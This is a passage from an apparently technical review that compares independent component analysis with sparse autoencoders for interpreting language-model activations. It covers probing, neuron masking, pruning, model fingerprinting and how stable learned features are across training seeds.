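Sparse probing tests how well a handful of components can identify a labelled concept. For example, the AG News dataset sorts articles into topics such as world news. To test that topic, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on each article and average each feature's values over the tokens.
2. Choose the *k* features whose averages differ most between world news and other articles.
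3. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, on only those *k* features.
4. Measure its accuracy on new articles.

Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative half so the probe could use either end alone. They averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers in each of the three models, and compared ICA with three alternatives:

- Public sparse autoencoders, with much larger dictionaries than ICA can produce.
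- PCA.
- ITDA, which builds its dictionary from a selection of the activations themselves. It adds an activation when the existing dictionary can't rebuild it accurately enough. According to *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, this takes about 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder.

ICA was competitive with the sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat several smaller sparse autoencoders, so dictionary size doesn't explain its performance. Liu and Han plot the scores as curves but give no table of values, so the margins are hard to judge.

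Sparse probing measures how concentrated the information is in a few components. A full set of ICA components contains the same information as the normalised activations, because each can be calculated from the other, so a linear probe that uses all the components has no more information than one trained on the normalised activations. ICA helps only if the probe can work well with a few components.

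Matching sparse autoencoders on this kind of test is also a modest achievement. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results. Liu and Han's results support ICA as a low-compute alternative to sparse autoencoders, but they don't show that it detects concepts better than an ordinary probe.

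### Can researchers remove one concept and leave the others?

A probe can use information that the network itself ignores. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) also changes the activations. Researchers train a probe for each class, such as world news, sport and business. They then set the *N* features most associated with one class to zero, rebuild the activation, and run all the probes again. The method that produced the features scores well if the probe for that class gets much worse and the others hardly change.

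If removing ten features lowers the world news probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 3 points, the score is 17 points. If all the probes lost 20 points, the score would be zero, because the features would carry general information and not just world news.

Liu and Han ran TPP on two datasets and compared ICA only with public sparse autoencoders. ICA did better when they removed a small or medium number of features. When they removed more, the sparse autoencoders did as well as ICA and sometimes better.

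This pattern is partly explained by the different number of features in each method. A GPT-2 layer with all 768 components has 1,536 halves, so removing 300 of them deletes about 20% of the representation. Removing 300 features from a dictionary of 16,000 deletes about 2%. It would be fairer to compare the methods when they do equal damage to the activation than when they remove an equal number of features.

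Liu and Han note that TPP can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings and shouldn't be the only evidence. TPP also measures the effect on the probes, not on the language model's output. To show that the model uses the gaming component, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the model gets worse at predicting the next word in gaming text but not elsewhere. Liu and Han suggest using ICA components to steer models in future work.

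### Switching off networks of neurons

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* studied a different kind of ICA result, groups of neurons that are active together, called functional networks. It masked (switched off) these neurons and measured the effect on the model's own performance.

Ten networks together contained less than 2% of the 9,216 neurons studied in GPT-2. For comparison, the researchers also masked 15% of the neurons at random. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy after fine-tuning on each task.

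| Task | No masking | 15% masked at random | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
| Are two questions equivalent? (QQP) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

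Masking the networks hurt performance far more than masking over seven times as many random neurons. With the networks masked, the model did little better than guessing on the sentiment task, which has only two possible answers.

On AG News, only four of the ten networks caused large drops in accuracy when masked alone. Masking any one of the other six lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. For example, accuracy fell to 67.5% when one network of 15 neurons was masked but stayed at 84.8% when another of the same size was masked.

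The four damaging networks may cause damage through the same few neurons. The ten lists contain 366 entries in total, but 2% of 9,216 is only 184, so the lists must overlap heavily if these are the same ten networks that the researchers masked together. Masking only the neurons that the four share would show whether the rest of each network matters.

A random mask is also a weak control. Some neurons in a language model have much larger activations than others, and removing those could damage the model whether or not they belong to a functional network. A better control would mask neurons that ICA did not select but that are in the same layers and have similar activity.

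The groups may also partly reflect an arbitrary choice of columns, because of how the study defined a neuron. It used the numbers that each block of neurons adds to the residual stream after a final linear step, and the network doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately.

Masking had a stronger effect on two larger models, but the results are harder to interpret. Masking ten networks reduced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the sentiment task from 84.4% to zero, and ChatGLM3-6B's from 93.9% to 14.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models must have largely stopped producing usable answers. This suggests a general breakdown in generating text rather than the loss of a particular ability. The main results for these two models don't include a random mask for comparison.

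The researchers also did the opposite, keeping only the neurons in the networks and masking the others. On AG News, GPT-2 reached 84.6% with 830 neurons (9% of the total) and 86.1% with 1,606 (17%), the latter matching the full model. A comparison with 1,606 random neurons would show how much of this striking result depends on ICA. The masking also left the attention layers, which move information between tokens, fully active.

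Masking a set of neurons, by setting their outputs to zero, can show that a model's performance depends on them, but not whether they work together as a unit or what they represent. Zeroing the outputs may also give later layers values they never normally receive, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would reduce this problem. Evidence for a specific function would be stronger if masking one set harmed performance on sentiment but not grammar, and masking another did the reverse. The model may still use a set of neurons even if masking it does no damage, because other neurons may be able to do the same job.

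Damage from masking isn't evidence of stability either. To see whether networks recurred, the researchers extracted ten template networks from 100 texts and compared them with networks from 100 other texts, each analysed separately. They counted a match if the Jaccard index was above 0.2, a level that two lists of 30 neurons would reach by sharing just 10. GPT-2 had up to 208 matches for a single template. ChatGLM3 had only 19 for all its templates combined, across four types of text, although masking its networks did severe damage. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and need more components, but the networks in ChatGLM3 may also not recur.

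### Using the networks to make models smaller

If functional networks contain a model's most important neurons, the neurons outside them should be safer to remove. Liu and colleagues tested this by pruning, which permanently removes parts of a model. They ran ICA on 3,200 text samples in groups of 40 and kept the neurons that appeared in the networks from at least one group.

This rule is much looser than the one in the gene studies. A neuron could qualify by appearing in the results for just one of the 80 groups, while a gene component had to recur in at least half of the runs. A loose rule made sense because Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid losing important neurons, but it means that good results after pruning aren't evidence that the individual networks are stable.

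The table shows the perplexity of the pruned models on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. FLAP is a competing method that scores neurons by how much their activity fluctuates. It also adds a correction for the removed neurons, so Liu and colleagues tested both methods with and without that correction.

| Model and share pruned | Original model | ICA | FLAP | ICA with correction | FLAP with correction |
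|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 20% | 11.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 20% | 11.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, 30% | 11.3 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 30% | 11.6 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 23.9 |

ICA did slightly better than FLAP at 20% pruning, but FLAP did better in three of the four comparisons at 30%. Three other pruning methods did much worse, with perplexities from 26 to 61 on Vicuna-7B at 20%. Results on question-answering and reasoning tasks were also mixed. Without the correction, ICA had the best score on five of seven benchmarks for Vicuna-7B at 20% (including perplexity) and four of seven for LLaMA2-7B.

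The small advantage at 20% could easily be noise. In a separate test on Vicuna-7B, Liu and colleagues varied the number of components per run and got perplexities of 22.3 with 10 components, 21.7 with 20, 23.2 with 64 and 18.9 with 128. Perplexity did not fall steadily as the number of components grew, since 64 did worse than both 10 and 20. Repeating the pruning with new seeds would show whether a difference of 0.3 is larger than the variation between runs.

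FLAP doesn't look for groups of neurons, yet it did about as well as ICA, which also weakens the argument for networks. The results show that ICA can select useful neurons, but not that the model keeps working because whole networks are preserved.

### Recognising related models

*FNF* uses functional networks to detect whether one language model is a modified copy of another. The researchers run both models on the same ten texts and extract 64 networks from each. For every network, they average the activity of its neurons at each token to get a curve over the text. They calculate the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, average each pair's correlation over the ten texts, and report the highest of the 4,096 averages.

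| Models compared | Relationship | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat | one fine-tuned from the other | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | common origin, 700 billion tokens of further training | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | common origin, 370 million tokens of further training | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | same family, different sizes | 0.46 |
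| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | unrelated | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 |

The related models scored higher than the unrelated ones, but the gap between 0.38 and 0.46 is narrow and there are few unrelated pairs. The amount of further training doesn't explain the scores either, since Vicuna had far less of it than Llemma but still had a lower correlation.

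Taking the highest of 4,096 correlations raises the score even for unrelated models, but chance alone can't explain values of 0.2 to 0.4. If the curves were random and each text had 300 independent tokens, the highest average correlation would be about 0.07. Unrelated models probably respond in similar ways to features of the text such as punctuation and common words. The score should therefore be compared with scores from a large set of unrelated models rather than with zero.

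In some cases FNF did better than CKA, a standard measure of how similar two sets of activations are. For the unrelated models Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, CKA gave 0.86 and FNF gave 0.26. For Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, a larger model built from Mistral-7B's weights, CKA gave 0.32 and FNF gave 0.57.

A fingerprint only has to be consistent, so these results don't show that the networks mean anything or that the models depend on them. When the researchers disguised a model by reordering and rescaling its parameters in ways that preserved its outputs, the correlation with the original stayed above 0.98. A harder test would be to rotate the residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights, because this would mix the columns that define the networks.

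## Are sparse autoencoders more stable, and do they find the same features?

The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns also depend on its random seed. Estimates of the share that recurs across seeds range from 30% to about 75%, partly because researchers trained different SAEs and partly because they counted matches differently. Barez and colleagues recommend that SAE researchers report stability across seeds, the share of features that never activate, and the share that duplicate others.

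### How many features recur with a new seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. Paulo and Belrose compared both:

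1. Compute the cosine between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Pair the features one to one so that the average cosine is as high as possible. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.
3. Do the same with the encoder directions.
4. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

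By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

Features that are missing from one other SAE tend to be missing from others too. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have no counterpart.

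Some of the features that didn't recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was 0.10. So a single SAE probably misses many meaningful features that an SAE trained from another seed would find.

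A shared seed can also create false agreement between SAEs. Another group had matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but the SAEs' developers told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs had started from the same seed. Some of the matches may therefore come from the starting weights rather than from the model.

### Why another study reports 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should aim for consistency across runs and measure it routinely. If features change with every run, nobody can reuse their labels or check a finding that depends on them. Applications such as steering also assume that the feature being changed is well defined.

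They report a consistency of 0.80 on Pythia-160M for TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. Their measure comes from research on ICA. It pairs the decoder directions one to one, as above, and averages the absolute cosines:

consistency = (1/*n*) Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the paired directions and *n* is the number of pairs.

The share of features that recurred depends on the threshold and on how the cosines are distributed, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% recurred. If 70% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.40, the average would be 0.80 and 70% would pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, all would pass at 0.7 and none at 0.9. In one comparison that Song and colleagues describe in more detail, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed at 0.7.

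The 0.80 is also closer to a best case than a typical one, because Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent one. They also used dictionaries with half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's, compared only decoder directions, and used a different part of the network, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

Agreement depended strongly on how often a feature was active. The average cosine was 0.51 for features active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million and 0.96 for those active on more than about 27,000 per million. Features with similar directions tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs with the least similar directions averaged 1.7.

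Song and colleagues also show theoretically that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if both rebuild the data perfectly, the data contain enough different combinations of features, and no two sets of *k* features can produce the same activation. In a simulation with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs of the right size recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

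Real SAEs are unlikely to have exactly as many features as the data, though. When Song and colleagues gave the SAE 160 features for data with only 80, the SAE matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but different runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare features, several learned directions can closely approximate the same true one, and each run learns different ones. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that either run is wrong. When the SAE had 80 features for 800 true ones, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs fell to 0.60.

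### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of SAE stability, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order for each. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of which were active on each token.

For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction. Dividing this count by 95 estimates the feature's reappearance probability. The average probability was about 0.75, which is also the expected share of features that recur in one other run. It is therefore comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42% but not with Song and colleagues' 0.80.

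Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features in this set-up were stable and 10% were unstable. Their comparison across layers found 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

The pairing method hardly affects these results. Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same counterpart, but one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same set of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.98. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two approaches.

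The threshold matters more. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, while the gene expression studies required a correlation of 0.9, or about 26 degrees. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so a match at that level isn't due to chance, but two matched features can still differ considerably. Raising the threshold lowered the share of stable features for every type of SAE.

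### Architecture, dictionary size and training

The table compares several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 layer. Variance explained measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
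| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version, the basic SAE with a penalty on the total strength of the features, was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. HierarchicalTopK, which has to work at several values of *k* at once, was in between. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. It explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active features but had only a third as many unstable features, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability.

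Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may be due to features that rarely activate. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many such features, which lowered the average cosine similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues gave inactive features an extra training signal, and almost none of their ReLU features were unstable.

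The effect of dictionary size isn't consistent either. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the size from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

On GPT-2, as the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. More data alone is therefore unlikely to eliminate unstable features.

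Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Heap and colleagues had shown that SAE features from random networks can have convincing explanations, and these features did too. But a far smaller share of them was stable than in the trained network, so in this case stability distinguished the trained network from the random one when explanations did not. This result doesn't settle whether the same is true of ICA, because the two methods search for different things.

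### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking some features, which means setting their strengths to zero, before the SAE rebuilt the activation. They measured how much variance the rebuilt activations still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token with them than with the originals.

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones, so by those averages the masked unstable features were active about 1.6 times as often in total. Masking them still did much less damage by both measures.

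This suggests that the features GPT-2 relies on most are the ones that recur. However, stable features were also more likely to have very high activations. The test matched features on how often they were active but not on how strongly, so some of the difference may come from activation strength.

Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "wr", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanation, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

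### Unstable features in a stable space

A feature can fail to recur because the new SAE has no features in that part of activation space, or because its features divide the same space along different axes. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the spaces that groups of features span.

They took the decoder directions of all the unstable features in one run and found the *r* perpendicular axes that best captured them. They then measured how well those axes captured the unstable features of another run. The axes did almost as well there as in the first run, although the individual features rarely reappeared.

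The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions uses, and is lower when a few dimensions dominate. It was 59% to 65% of the full 768 dimensions for unstable features, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features.

That is still roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between two such spaces is expected by chance. The close match between results within and across runs is better evidence that the space recurs.

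Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A random direction in a plane has a 25% chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any given direction in that plane, so these features recurred about as often as if each new run had placed one random direction there.

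This resembles ICA with Gaussian sources, where runs find the same subspace but different axes within it, though the causes can differ. Gaussian sources have no true axes to find, whereas the 20 features in the SAE simulation had definite directions that the SAEs missed. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered those directions by clustering the SAE's errors combined with its unstable features, but they had to know how many features to look for.

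They don't claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features of many runs, much as biologists combine ICA runs into robust components:

1. Pool the decoder directions from several SAEs.
2. Go through them one at a time, keeping a direction only if its cosine with every direction already kept is below 0.7.
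3. Estimate how often each remaining direction reappears across the runs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that reappear most often, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE had far fewer unstable features but explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It also did about as well on benchmarks, slightly better on two and slightly worse on two others. An SAE built from the directions that reappeared least did worse than one that started from random weights and received the same brief training.

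When the gene studies cluster ICA runs, they average all the copies of a component, while the SAE method keeps only the first copy, including its errors. The gene studies also require a component to appear in at least half of the runs. The SAE method instead keeps a fixed number of features, and in one of the pooled SAEs, the least common of these had reappeared in only about 30% of runs.

The brief training at the end also moved some features towards directions that reappear less often, probably because those directions help with reconstruction. The published figures for the original directions therefore don't guarantee that the final ones are stable. ICA avoids this problem because researchers normally use the centre of a cluster unchanged.

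### A stable dictionary can give unstable codes

All the comparisons so far concern directions. An SAE also computes which features are active on each token, and how strongly. This list of strengths is called the code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and rebuild the data equally well but still produce different codes.

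Their proof uses a dictionary with four directions in one plane. Here is a version with numbers:

- *a* = (1, 0)
- *b* = (0, 1)
- *c* = (0.894, 0.447)
- *d* = (0.447, 0.894)

Suppose an activation is (3, 3) and the SAE may use two features. It can use *a* and *b*, each with strength 3, or *c* and *d*, each with strength 2.24. Both codes are equally sparse and rebuild the activation perfectly, but they share no active features, so a researcher would get two different explanations of the same token from the same dictionary.

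To rule this out, features that could replace each other must be close to perpendicular. For a dictionary *D* and a list of strengths *z*, Nelson and colleagues require

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

A small δ means the rebuilt activation has almost the same length as the list of strengths. The classical version of this condition, the restricted isometry property, applies to every combination of *k* features, far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues apply it only to combinations that occur in the data. They combine the features active on one input with those active on another, and require the condition to hold for any strengths those features could have.

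The four-direction example fails this test. Subtracting the second code from the first gives strengths of 3, 3, −2.24 and −2.24. The activation rebuilt from these nonzero strengths is zero, so the left-hand inequality is false for any δ below 1.

Two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign, if the condition holds, reconstruction error is low, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. With everything else fixed, the remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues later checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

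They then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. The first allows negative strengths, so one feature can replace two opposite ones. The second adds a penalty that encourages the condition above, and they call the resulting version iSAE. The third replaces the simple encoder with one that refines the code over several iterations. The table shows the results on a layer of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active on each token. The overlap is the Jaccard index between the sets of features active on the same token in two runs.

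| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active features match, and 0.63 means about 31. The largest gain came from allowing negative strengths. The penalty, the part most closely connected to the theorem, lowered the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 on DINOv2, an image model. The multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction but the lowest overlap.

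The results were much better on simulated data, where all three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11 to nearly 1. The simulations also show more clearly that the encoder can cause instability. With negative strengths but no other changes, the dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.94, but the active features overlapped by only 0.49. When a slower algorithm chose the features from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91. Nelson and colleagues suspect that difficulties in training explain most of the remaining instability on real activations.

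A full-size ICA fit avoids this problem because it has only as many components as the activations have dimensions. Once the directions are fixed, exactly one list of scores reconstructs each activation.

### Stability where the activity is

Whether SAEs look stable can depend on which features are counted. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on SigLIP2, which represents images and text in the same space. The average similarity between paired features from different runs was only 0.16.

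They then ranked the features by energy, meaning average strength over the dataset. The top 512 features had about 99% of the total energy, and their average similarity across runs was 0.92. Given the average over all features, the other 3,584 must have had an average similarity of roughly 0.05, which is no higher than for unrelated directions. These features were so rarely active that training may have changed them very little.

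A single average over the whole dictionary is therefore misleading here. The figure for high-energy features is also incomplete, since a researcher may need a rare feature. Energy also isn't a perfect guide to stability. Paulo and Belrose found that many of the features that failed to recur were active more often than those that recurred in every run.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures of images and text. The mixture strongly affected how many features of each kind the SAEs found, but the features with the most energy stayed fairly similar across mixtures.

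### Restricting what the dictionary can learn

Another approach is to constrain the SAE's dictionary directions. In the archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues (2025), each direction must lie within the convex hull of the training data, meaning it is a weighted average of real activations. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made dictionaries more similar across runs.

The original tests used vision models, so they don't show how well the method works on language. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstruction. A restriction can also make runs agree without making the features more accurate.

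Whitening involves a similar tradeoff. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the training loss to give more weight to errors in low-variance directions, which is closely related to training on whitened activations. This reduced the number of unstable features but made reconstruction substantially worse.

### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

Liu and Han compared their ICA components with public SAEs for the same layers. For each component, they found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to the component's writing direction. Most components had a moderately similar SAE feature throughout all three models. The table shows the components with the lowest, median and highest cosine among those that annotators had labelled in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The last column gives the SAE feature's rank among all SAE features at the token where the component was strongest.

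| Model | Label of ICA component | Cosine with nearest SAE feature | Rank of SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Water, Removed | 0.10 | inactive |
| GPT-2 | After | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 | 71 in No. | 0.09 | inactive |
| Gemma 2 | Accusation of bad behavior | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 | Female-centered narrative | 0.73 | 3 |

The median for Qwen 3.5 2B Base was similar, at 0.42, and the highest value was 0.68. At the seed studies' threshold of 0.7, none of the sampled Qwen components would count as an SAE feature, and at least half of those from the other two models wouldn't either.

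But the median is still far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 30,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. An ICA component can also be closely related to several SAE features without having a high cosine with any of them. If it were the sum of five equally strong, perpendicular features, its cosine with each would be only 0.45.

A higher cosine does not always mean more similar behaviour. The SAE feature nearest to the "After" component had a cosine of only 0.44 with it, but was the strongest SAE feature at that component's top token. The feature nearest to "Conditional repetition" had a cosine of 0.75, but ranked only 14th at that component's top token. These ranks come from one token per component, so comparing scores over many tokens would be a better test.

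Liu and Han plotted the strongest ICA components and SAE features for a sentence about visiting a bank. The SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This is consistent with SAEs being trained to use few features at a time, but one sentence isn't enough to show that the difference is general.

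Comparing the two methods can also expose poor labels. The SAE feature nearest to "Female-centered narrative" had a public label about positive affirmations and encouragement, but encouragement alone doesn't explain how its scores varied. The feature scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's passion for books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 when the sentence was about a man, and 40.75 when the man's passion was for cars, football and video games.

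None of these studies refitted both ICA and SAEs with several seeds on the same activations, so they don't show which method is more stable. The reported percentages can't be compared directly either, because the gene studies, in which 40% to 87% of ICA components were robust, used different data and a different matching rule.
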